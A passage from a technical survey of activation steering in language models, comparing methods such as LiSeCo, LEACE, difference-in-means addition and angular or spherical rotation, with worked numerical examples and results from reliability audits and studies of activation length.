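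This is the shortest-step formula with c = ln(p/(1 − p)), the score that corresponds to the limit p. A limit of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, so (3, 4) would move to (−0.5, 0.5). A limit of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6 and requires a step of length 8.2. A limit of one in a hundred million, which is a million times stricter, corresponds to a score of about −18.4 and requires a step of length 18, a little more than twice as long.

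LiSeCo finds the shortest step for each layer separately, so the steps together may not be the shortest in total. Finding the shortest total would require accounting for how a change at one layer affects the next. Cheng and Amo Alonso decided against this because the layers are nonlinear and the calculation would be slow.

The formula guarantees that the probe's score will be within the range, but it guarantees nothing about the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that the guarantee would extend to the text if the probe's score equalled the score of the resulting text for every possible activation, which they say rarely holds in practice. In their experiments with Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, stricter limits steadily reduced the share of negative, toxic or English text. The method could set the share of English anywhere from 0 to 1, but even extreme limits left some negative and toxic text.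 It controlled sentiment over a wider range than toxicity even though the toxicity probes were more accurate (about 90%, against 80%), so a more accurate probe doesn't necessarily give better control.

LoReFT, which learns its changes from examples, sets several projections at once. It uses a matrix R whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors. For each activation, it computes a target for every row and changes the activation so that its projections onto the rows match the targets. Cheng and Amo Alonso show that LoReFT's formula gives the shortest change that does this.

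### Maps with the least average squared distance

LiSeCo minimises the distance it moves each activation separately. LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) minimises the average squared distance over a whole dataset. It also has the more demanding goal that, after the change, no linear probe should predict the concept better than a constant guess.

Setting one probe's score doesn't achieve this. Suppose the average English activation minus the average Spanish one is (1, 0), and we move each activation by the shortest step that gives it a score of 5 under w = (1, 1). The averages now differ by (0.5, −0.5), so a new probe with weights (1, −1) can still distinguish the languages.

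For a concept with two classes, linear probes become useless exactly when the classes have the same average activation. LEACE looks for an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a vector, that makes the averages equal at the lowest cost. For two classes the solution is

h′ = h − ((w·h − w·μ)/(w·Δμ))Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, μ is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula uses a probe to measure how much of the concept is present and the difference in means to remove it.

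In the example, let the first entry have a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1, with a covariance of −1 between them. Then Σ⁻¹Δμ is (1, 1), the weights we have been using. If the average score is 5, LEACE moves (3, 4) to (1, 4). This is further than the shortest step, which ends at (2, 3), but it makes the class averages equal. Replacing the first entry of every activation with its average would also make them equal, but at an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. The two entries tend to vary in opposite directions, so some of the variation unrelated to language cancels out in their sum, and LEACE leaves that variation in place.

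LEACE's solution is also the same for every inner product, so it doesn't depend on choosing the Euclidean one. The condition on the averages fixes how each entry of the change must vary with the concept. In any coordinates, the smallest change that meets this condition uses the same score, w·h, for every entry. Stretching an axis therefore alters the measured size of the change but not which map is best. LEACE uses the covariance of the data where the shortest-step formula uses the dot product.

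In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) applied the least-squares idea to steering. Suppose we want to change the activations of negative reviews so that their average equals that of positive reviews. The changes must then average Δμ. Any variation in the changes from one review to another increases their average squared length without helping to match the averages. The solution with the smallest average squared length is therefore to add Δμ to every activation, which is difference-in-means steering with a strength of 1. This argument works for any inner product, so the justification doesn't depend on Euclidean geometry. However, it applies to groups rather than individual texts, and it doesn't justify a strength of 3.

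*Representation Surgery* also considers matching the spread of the target group. In one dimension, this means subtracting the old average, rescaling to the new spread and adding the new average. Suppose projections onto s have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for negative reviews, and an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 for positive ones. Our activation has a projection of 3, one standard deviation above the negative average, so its new projection is 7 + 2 = 9. It moves to (9, 4), whereas adding the difference in means would give (8, 4). In more than one dimension, many affine maps produce the target group's average and covariance, and which of them moves activations the least depends on the inner product.

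A related method, Linear AcT, avoids this problem by treating each entry of the activation separately. For each entry, it learns a multiplier and a constant that bring the source examples close to the target examples. This is simple and fast, but the resulting map depends on the axes the model uses to store activations. Rotating activation space first would generally produce a different map, even though all Euclidean distances would stay the same.

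### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

The formulas don't determine which layer to change. Researchers usually try many and keep the one that works best, which varies with the concept and the model. When Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, it had an effect even at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. At layer 6, over 90% of steered texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% of unsteered ones. Herbster and colleagues got their best results for honesty and compassion around layers 26 and 29 of an 80-layer Llama model. Michaelov and colleagues found that a difference in means worked best in the final third of the layers for switching the output language of a small Llama model.

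LiSeCo works better when it corrects many layers instead of one. In Cheng and Amo Alonso's test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correcting one middle layer produced text that a separate language classifier rated, on average, 0.78 likely to be Spanish. Correcting every layer from the eighth onwards raised this to 0.99. Correcting the earlier layers too brought no further gain, and the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable it is under another language model, rose from 11 to 22.

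Token position matters both when calculating the steering direction and when applying it. To calculate the direction, contrastive activation addition and LiSeCo use the activation at the last token of each example, the only one that can draw on the whole text. Herbster and colleagues average activations over all the tokens of a response but steer individual tokens, so they checked that the two groups were still separate for individual tokens. To apply the direction, activation addition changes activations at chosen positions in the prompt, while contrastive activation addition changes them at every token the model generates. Herbster and colleagues treat the choice of positions as a setting to tune, and try steering either the whole text or only the response.

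Published steering strengths are hard to compare because they multiply vectors of different lengths. Turner and colleagues call strengths below 15 typical, but when Cheng and Amo Alonso reimplemented activation addition on newer models, strengths of 1 and above produced strings of repeated tokens. Herbster and colleagues scale the vector so that a strength of 1 moves an activation by the gap between the two groups' average projections, which makes the number easier to interpret. They then choose the layer and strength that give the highest score for the trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. Language models do the scoring, so the choice of strength depends on how the text is rated rather than on distance in activation space.

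### Comparisons from 2026

Herbster and colleagues compared fixed addition, target projection and reflection using the same directions, so any differences in the results must come from how far each method moves an activation and which activations it leaves alone. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion with each method. On Llama, all three methods restored much of each trait, scoring about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty and 71 to 78 for compassion.

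The methods differed more in their side effects. At the settings that worked best, fixed addition lowered results on all three tests of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved ability best, and target projection did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty. On that model, activations for questions unrelated to honesty fell near or below the threshold, so target projection moved them all the way to the target. Reflection moves activations near the threshold only slightly, which probably explains why it did less damage.

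Michaelov and colleagues compared LiSeCo with difference-in-means steering for switching languages. They gave eight models the beginning of a story in one language and steered them to write the last sentence in another, across 12 pairings of English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. A sentence counted as a success only if it was in the right language, reasonably well formed, and closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one. LiSeCo did better on five models and difference in means on two, with no clear difference on the eighth. A single LiSeCo setting, a limit of one in a hundred million, worked best for most models, while difference in means needed its layer chosen for each model.

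This is good evidence that LiSeCo needs less tuning, but weaker evidence that shorter steps are better. LiSeCo corrected every layer, while difference in means changed only one. In preliminary tests on a small Llama model, applying LiSeCo to a single layer did substantially worse on average than either difference in means or LiSeCo on every layer, so the advantage may come from repeated correction rather than the length of each step. One of LiSeCo's developers, Carmen Amo Alonso, also worked on the comparison.

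LiSeCo's failures seem to come from its probe. With EuroLLM, a European multilingual model, LiSeCo could steer into English from any of the languages, but otherwise only from English to Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on two languages divides all of activation space between them, so the "Hindi" side of an English–Hindi boundary also contains activations for every other language. The shortest step out of English could then lead to any of them. Similarly, when Cheng and Amo Alonso steered Gemma towards Spanish on unfamiliar kinds of text, the model often wrote French or Portuguese. A difference in means is less prone to this problem because it points from the average of one language to the average of the other.

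Macocco and colleagues compared three methods that steer activations (contrastive activation addition, ITI and Linear AcT) with prompting and fine-tuning, which don't. They tried to make models write about 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots. Contrastive activation addition offered the best balance of effectiveness and fluency among the steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning beat all three. For reducing toxicity, the order was reversed. Models trained to follow instructions barely responded to being steered towards a concept. This seems to conflict with Herbster and colleagues' success on such models, but the tasks were different. Herbster and colleagues were restoring honesty and compassion, which these models usually show unless a prompt suppresses them, while Macocco and colleagues were pushing models towards a topic nobody had asked about.

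## How well do these measurements predict and control what a model writes?

A steering vector that works on average can still push many individual answers the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect on each input separately. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most about a model's personality or attitudes, such as whether it would accept a change to its goals. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour being tested and one that doesn't, labelled A and B in random order.

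For each dataset, they computed a difference in means from activations at the answer letter, using one middle layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They added this vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the desired answer's lead (its score minus the other answer's). Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these leads against strength. If the lead rises from 1 to 3 as the strength goes from 0 to 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour makes it less likely.

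Slopes varied widely between inputs in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results in 36 datasets from the same collection. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others at a steering strength of 1. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test inputs, and this share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

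Some of these reversals come from the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that steerability often depended on whether the desired answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though they had balanced these in the data. Steering towards accepting changed goals, for instance, worked better when the desired answer was B. Suppose a vector raises the desired answer's lead by 0.5 on every question, but also raises A's score relative to B's by 1. The lead then rises by 1.5 when the desired answer is A and falls by 0.5 when it is B, so half the inputs reverse although the average effect is positive. The answer's letter and its "Yes" or "No" wording explained much of the variation in steerability between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

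The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that success depends more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model. Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering usually worked well with these instructions on the same datasets where it worked well without them (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). However, vectors transferred somewhat less well between prompts that made the unsteered model behave differently, which is a drawback because steering is meant to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

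### Open-ended text and the competition from prompting

A multiple-choice audit measures the scores of two tokens, so it doesn't show how well steering controls a paragraph. Results for longer text are more mixed. The honesty direction that Herbster and colleagues computed from 50 scenarios also worked in settings quite unlike them. It raised scores on MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, and reduced deception in a game among several models. It also doubled the rate at which investigators uncovered behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

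Whether steering works better than prompting depends on the task. The best-known comparison is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, which Herbster and colleagues cite for the finding that prompting and fine-tuning outperform steering. A 2026 comparison by Macocco and colleagues found the same ranking for everyday concepts but the opposite one for toxicity. Steering can also help when the prompt itself is the problem, as in Herbster and colleagues' tests with malicious system prompts.

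A prompt changes the activations at every layer, and by different amounts for different inputs. If a fixed steering vector at one layer works less well than a prompt, its direction may be poor, or no single direction may be able to match those changes. The comparison alone doesn't show which is the cause.

### Predicting success from the two groups of activations

If steering success depends on the dataset, we may be able to predict it from the activations before steering. Braun and colleagues found two predictors. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference within each pair of examples. To compute the other, they project both groups of activations onto the line through the groups' averages, then divide the gap between the averages by the typical spread within a group. A gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 2 in each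 group gives a score of 2. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets that scored high on these measures.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personality, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. At each layer, they used half of the examples to build the vector and compute four statistics, and the other half to measure steerability.

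Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |Δμ|² / (total variance of the positive group + total variance of the negative group)

Here Δμ is the difference between the two groups' means, and a group's total variance is the sum of the variances of all the entries. If Δμ is (2, 0) and every entry has a variance of 1 in both groups, the ratio is 4/(2 + 2) = 1.

Across all models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Some layers and datasets are easier to steer than others, which could produce a correlation by itself. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what remained, which amounts to comparing datasets at the same layer. They then did the same with each dataset's average to compare layers within a dataset.

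| Statistic | What it measures | Correlation, controlling for layer | Correlation, controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between the groups relative to their spread | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | Agreement between individual differences and the steering vector | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions suffice to separate the groups | 0.60 | 0.47 |
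| Intrinsic dimension | Number of dimensions the individual differences occupy | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Rank correlations for the signal-to-noise ratio were 0.72 when controlling for layer and 0.56 when controlling for dataset, so the ratio is better at ranking datasets than at choosing a layer. Both figures rest on less independent evidence than they appear to, because neighbouring layers share much of the same running total.

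The ratio may predict steerability merely because it contains the length of the steering vector. Steerability is the effect per unit of strength, so doubling the vector would roughly double it. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the squared length alone on the personality datasets. Its correlation with steerability was 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models, where the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. Length therefore accounts for part of the result in some models, and the spread usually adds information.

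The ratio also depends on the Euclidean metric. If a model stored the second entry at twice the size and its later layers compensated for the change, adding the new difference in means would have the same effect on the output. But the total variances in the example would rise from 2 to 5, and the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.4. A ratio high enough to predict success in one model may therefore be too low to predict it in another.

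### What the synthetic experiment adds

To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. Each activation was a sum of the concept's vector and 20 to 120 vectors for unrelated features, drawn from a larger collection. On average, activations in the positive group contained slightly more of the concept's vector. They ran 6,000 simulations, varying the size of this difference, the number of active features and how much the features' vectors overlapped.

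Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the cosine similarity between the difference in means and the true direction. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio correlated much more weakly with the number of active features (−0.33) and hardly at all with the greatest overlap between vectors (−0.01). They take this as support for the idea that separation predicts steerability because it indicates how accurately the difference in means recovers the concept's direction.

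This strong correlation follows almost automatically from the design. The unrelated features had the same distribution in both groups, so only sampling noise could pull the difference in means away from the true direction. Let T be the sum of the two groups' total variances, n the number of pairs and g the true gap. The squared length of the difference in means is then about g² + T/n, of which g² lies along the true direction. Dividing both by T gives

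cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

With 400 pairs, as in the simulations, a ratio of 0.01 gives a cosine of about 0.87. A larger sample would bring the cosine closer to 1 for any concept with a real gap.

Sampling noise can't be the main cause of the reversals that Braun and colleagues found. Steering vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99, while those computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely. The simulation therefore supports using enough data, but it includes no nonlinear concepts and no unrelated features that differ between the groups.

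### Different vectors can produce the same behaviour

Braun and colleagues built their vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer letter. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet vectors from all seven kinds moved the scores in the desired direction on average, and no kind was clearly best.

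Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason why this could happen. Adding a small step v to an activation changes the token scores by approximately Jv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each token's score changes with each entry of the activation. If there is a vector n for which Jn = 0, then

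J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v and v + n have the same effect. Any multiple of n would do as well, so infinitely many steering vectors fit the same behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the observations can't single out one value in this way.

In the toy model with "king" and "queen", only the second entry of the last activation affects the probabilities. The steering vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1) therefore have identical effects on the probabilities, although their cosine similarity is −0.8. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have opposite effects, although their cosine similarity is 0.8.

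The argument is less conclusive for a real model. It covers only small steps, and J differs between prompts, so n would have to be a direction that has no effect on the output for any prompt. Such a direction may not exist, because a model scores many more tokens than its activation has entries. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that at least 86% of dimensions are inert, but they base this figure on how activations vary across 200 prompts. Pushing along a direction in which activations rarely vary could still have a large effect, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection between variation and effect.

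Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits, including formality and sentiment. They added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to each steering vector and rated the resulting text with classifiers. The average difference in ratings was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. But they don't report the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect the text to change little.

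A further test added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. This shifted Qwen's token scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering had, and Llama's by 54% to 84%, so it had a large effect on the output. Replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the scores even more, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but replacement is also a larger change. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, and the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.41 times their length. If the output responded equally to all directions, adding the perpendicular vector would therefore change the scores about 0.71 times as much as replacement did. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

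They also compared differences in means with the directions in which activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This comparison doesn't include the unsteered model, so two vectors that both had very little effect would also get similar scores. The prompt experiment by Braun and colleagues is better evidence that quite different vectors can steer about equally well, because it measured every effect against the unsteered model.

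The choice of direction can still matter. In Marks and Tegmark's smaller model, steering with a difference in means worked far better than steering with a probe's weights. Two vectors can also make text equally formal but have different effects on its other properties, which a formality classifier wouldn't detect.

Cosine similarity is a poor test of whether two steering vectors do the same thing, unless it is very close to 1 and the vectors' lengths match. A low value can come from differences that don't affect the trait, and vectors with a fairly high value can still differ in ways that do. A study that finds a cosine similarity of 0.2 between "honesty" vectors from two datasets hasn't shown that the model has two concepts of honesty. A better test would be to add each vector on the same prompts, at strengths that change the trait equally, and compare the other changes in the output. Cosine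 similarity is still useful for checking whether a procedure gives a stable vector when repeated on new data.

### What the failures can tell us about their cause

A badly chosen steering strength can ruin a text, but it doesn't easily explain why steering would have the opposite of the intended effect. As long as the output responds roughly in proportion to the step, changing the step's size changes the size of the effect, not its sign. Tan and colleagues fitted their slopes across strengths on both sides of zero, so the negative slopes aren't simply a result of steps that were too large. Strength matters more for side effects, as Herbster and colleagues showed by comparing fixed and variable steps.

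A poor direction is a more likely explanation. Small samples can produce one, but Braun and colleagues built their vectors from hundreds of examples and found them stable, which rules out this cause for their datasets. A stable vector can still include something unwanted, such as a push towards the letter A. That would explain some of the reversals Tan and colleagues found, and removing the push might prevent them. However, the seven kinds of prompt produced quite different directions with similar reliability, so changing the training prompts alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

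Alternatively, the concept may not be linear. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours. We would then expect poor separation and low agreement between pairs, but we would expect the same if a dataset mixed several behaviours, each with its own direction, because the average might suit none of them. Tan and colleagues raise both explanations without testing them. We could distinguish them by grouping the examples by the direction of their differences and building a separate vector for each group. If these vectors worked reliably on new examples from their own groups, the dataset was a mixture.

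Successful steering over a short distance is also weak evidence that a concept is linear, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Tan and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis is stronger, because it requires the same direction to work everywhere. Their tests with changed prompts are therefore more informative than a high average on familiar prompts, and the results support the hypothesis for some behaviours but not others.

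The choice of inner product can't explain the reversals in these audits. Tan et al. and Braun et al. added differences in means at fixed multipliers, which involves no lengths or angles, so replacing the dot product would have left every vector and reversal unchanged. A different inner product could change the statistics that predict success, or the step that researchers derive from a probe. If the problem is that activations for a behaviour follow a curve, no inner product will straighten it, and researchers have to change the fixed step instead.

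## Does steering work through an activation's direction or its length?

Adding a concept's vector to an activation turns the activation towards the concept, as rotation does. In the earlier example, adding 5s to h = (3, 4), with s = (1, 0), gave (8, 4). This raises the length from 5 to 8.94 and the cosine similarity with s from 0.60 to 0.89. Rotating h to the same angle without changing its length gives (4.47, 2.24). The two results point in the same direction, so any difference between their effects must come from length.

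How much a step turns and lengthens an activation depends on where the activation starts. A step of size λ along s multiplies the length by

√(1 + (2λ(s·h) + λ²)/|h|²)

Adding λv to h = (3, 4), with λ = 5 and the unit vector v = (1, 0), gives (8, 4), which is 1.79 times as long as h. The same step takes (−3, 4) to (2, 4), which is about 11% shorter. It takes (30, 40), which is ten times as long as h, to (35, 40), increasing the length by 6% and the cosine with v only from 0.60 to 0.66.

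Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, measured activations in six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and found that their length grows roughly exponentially with depth, at different rates even within one model family. The same steering strength may therefore change an activation's direction sharply at an early layer but barely at a late one.

### Why normalisation favours direction

Before each attention and feed-forward block, these models rescale the activation with RMSNorm. It divides every entry by the root mean square of the entries, then multiplies each one by a weight learned in training. Without the learned weights, (8, 4) and (4.47, 2.24) both become (1.26, 0.63). The next block therefore receives the same input in both cases and adds the same vector to the activation.

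Length still matters after that, because the block adds its result to the original activation, not the rescaled copy. Suppose the block adds (−1, 2). The longer activation becomes (7, 6), with a cosine of 0.76 to s, and the shorter one becomes (3.47, 4.24), with a cosine of 0.63. Later blocks turn a long activation less than a short one, so extra length helps any steering persist.

### Two ways to rotate

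Vu and Nguyen's method, angular steering, rotates activations within a fixed plane. They compute a difference in means at every normalisation point in the model and choose the one most similar to the rest as the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the main direction in which the candidates vary, adjusted to be at right angles to b₁. With p for the projection of h onto the plane and θ for the target angle, the formula is

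h′ = h − p + |p|(cos θ × b₁ + sin θ × b₂)

Suppose h = (3, 4, 12) and the plane is spanned by the first two axes. Then p is (3, 4, 0), with length 5. Rotating h to a target angle of 26.6° in the plane gives (4.47, 2.24, 12). The third entry and the total length, 13, stay the same. An adaptive version rotates only the activations with a positive projection onto b₁. Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation to the rescaled copy that each block reads, so they don't directly change the running total.

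One of their tests used a plane for sadness and happiness. They tried target angles in steps of 10° and had another model rate the emotion of the resulting texts. Happiness rose between 0° and 140°, stayed high until at least 180°, and fell to a low level by 310°. When asked how it was feeling, the steered model said at 0° that it was "just numb" and at 230° that it was "absolutely fabulous and full of joy".

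Vu and Nguyen also show that addition is a special case of rotation if the activation's length is held fixed. Adding a vector can turn an activation by any angle short of 180°, and removing a projection turns it perpendicular to the concept. In their comparison on controlling refusals, carefully tuned addition scored within two percentage points of adaptive rotation on every measure in all six models. Rotation's advantage there was that it was easier to tune, since it needed one angle between 0° and 360°, while addition needed a strength with no upper limit for each layer.

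In spherical steering, You, Deng and Chen (2026) rotate each activation in the plane that contains both the activation and the concept direction. Let θ be the angle between h and s, and let t be the fraction of that angle to cover. The new activation is

h′ = |h| × [sin((1−t)θ)/sin θ × h/|h| + sin(tθ)/sin θ × s]

For (3, 4), θ is 53.1°, and t = 0.5 gives (4.47, 2.24). As t changes, the activation follows a great circle, the shortest path along the surface of a sphere.

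The plane that You and colleagues use contains the whole activation, so turning the activation towards s shrinks its other components, and at t = 1 only the concept direction is left. A fixed plane usually contains only a small part of the activation, and rotation leaves the rest unchanged. This may help to explain another of Vu and Nguyen's results. When they rotated activations all the way round the plane containing the activation and the concept, the highest perplexity at any angle was greater than with the fixed plane in all six models. For the smallest Qwen model it was 57, compared with 4 for the fixed plane. They attribute the difference to unrelated features in the moving plane.

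### What the first comparisons leave open

You et al. tested their rotation method, spherical steering, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, spherical steering raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 38% to 53%, while contrastive activation addition raised it to 41%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, spherical steering raised the score from 39% to 52%, compared with 43% for addition. When the models wrote their own answers, spherical steering improved a combined score for truth and informativeness in both models, whereas addition lowered it in Qwen.

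Some of these gains come from a gate that You and colleagues add to the rotation, not from keeping the length fixed. The gate sets t separately for each token and leaves unchanged any activation that already points sufficiently towards truth. In their tests, rotation without the gate still beat addition, but the gate prevented much of the damage at high strengths. Sadeghi and Becker later used the gated method to compare steering directions. They warned that some of their results mix the effects of the rotation and the gate, because the gate can open more on the task than on the neutral text used to match side effects.

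Preserving length doesn't prevent oversteering either. When You et al. raised the rotation strength from 0.4 to 1 in a Llama model without instruction training, the share of truthful answers rose from 49% to 97%, but the share of informative ones fell from 97% to 12%. The prompt allowed the reply "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, so the model had probably stopped answering most questions.

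The average activations for true and false answers differed in length by less than 1% at every layer of the Llama model, which suggests that length doesn't indicate whether an answer is true. This result doesn't show whether a steering method can change length without side effects or must keep it constant.

### Does length carry any of the concept?

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) examined the two questions separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxic comments and two on the sentiment of film reviews. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw activations, one on activations rescaled to unit length, and one on length alone.

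Rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations. Probes that used length alone were between 45% and 58% accurate, close to guessing. On one sentiment dataset, for example, the length-only probe for the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 53.4%, while the other two probes scored 92.5% and 92.4%.

If all activations had nearly the same length, rescaling them would change little and the test would be uninformative. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore also measured how much length varies, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. At the last token of a prompt, three-quarters of the way through the network, this was 6–9% for the Llama and Qwen models and 53% for Gemma. This makes Gemma the most demanding test, and its probes too were as accurate without length as with it, although none was very accurate (58–75%).

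The variation in length also depends on which tokens we compare. Across all the tokens of a prompt, it ranged from 100% to 479%, partly because the first token's activation is often far longer than the others in Llama and Qwen. Among generated tokens, it was 11–21% in the instruction-trained models. Activations therefore don't lie on one sphere, and a rotation that "preserves length" keeps each token's activation at its own distance from zero.

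The probe results are good evidence that an activation's direction encodes these concepts. But they only concern yes-or-no distinctions, so length may still reflect something graded, such as the intensity of a sentiment.

### Six steering rules at matched angles

Aparin and Gaintseva then compared six ways of steering with the same difference in means, rescaled to length one. The table applies them to two activations of length 5. I set all six to bring the first, (3, 4), to a cosine of 0.89 with the steering vector, so that the second shows how they differ.

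| Rule | Result for (3, 4) | Result for (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5s | (8, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Add 5s, then restore the length | (4.47, 2.24) | (3.54, 3.54) |
| Add whatever multiple of s gives the target cosine | (8, 4) | (10, 5) |
| Rotate to the target cosine | (4.47, 2.24) | (4.47, 2.24) |
| Rotate by a fixed 26.6° | (4.47, 2.24) | (2.24, 4.47) |
| Rotate to the target cosine, then multiply the length by 1.2 | (5.37, 2.68) | (5.37, 2.68) |

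The third rule, which I'll call matched addition, uses a different strength for each token. With c for the current cosine and γ for the target, the strength is

α = |h|(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For (3, 4), this is 5 × (1.6 − 0.6) = 5.

 

Matched addition and rotation to the target cosine always produce the same direction, so the resulting activations differ only in length. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept, matched addition to a cosine of 0.7 makes it 40% longer.

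Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token at a single layer, with target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Adding with a fixed strength or rotating by a fixed angle gives different tokens different cosines, so for these methods they adjusted the strength or angle until the average cosine matched the target. They measured the intended effect on each dataset, accuracy on a general knowledge test, and perplexity on Wikipedia passages. Higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

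Matched addition and rotation performed similarly at low targets. At high targets, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and caused a greater loss of general knowledge, though the intended effects were still similar on average. This counts against the idea that keeping an activation's original length protects the model.

Restoring an activation's original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference to either the intended effect or perplexity, so extra length doesn't help under every steering rule. Rotating activations by a fixed angle raised perplexity far more at high targets than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length, although both methods preserve length. Adding a fixed vector hardly turns a very long activation, such as that of a prompt's first token, but rotating by a fixed angle turns it as much as any other. This difference could account for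 some of the extra perplexity, though Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test it.

By contrast, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that in its tests of safety steering, a rotation that preserved each activation's length worked better on harmful prompts than a matched additive update that changed it. Whether extra length helps may therefore depend on the task and on how far the method turns each activation.

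### How much does extra length help?

The sixth rule gives the cleanest test because it changes length while leaving every token's direction fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the length by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The middle columns show perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The last column shows the average improvement in the intended effect at the original length, in percentage points.

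| Target cosine | Length × 0.9 | Original length | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, increasing the activation's length by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs. Changing the length moved the intended effect by at most 2.5 points at any target. Length therefore affects how much steering damages the text but has little influence on whether the concept appears.

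The practical benefit is smaller than the factor of 1.8 suggests. A model whose perplexity has risen 84-fold is very unlikely to write usable text, even if 152-fold is worse. The intended effect was also weaker at 0.7 than at 0.3, so there is no reason to steer that hard. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the effect by less than one point but more than quadrupled perplexity at the original length. At 0.3, which looks like the best compromise of the four settings, extra length reduced perplexity by only about 1%.

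### Is it a matter of capacity?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length partly determines how much information an activation can hold. If steering puts a strong concept into an activation while keeping its length fixed, less room would remain for the other information the model needs to write coherently. A longer activation would have more room. They offer this as a hypothesis, and none of their experiments measures capacity.

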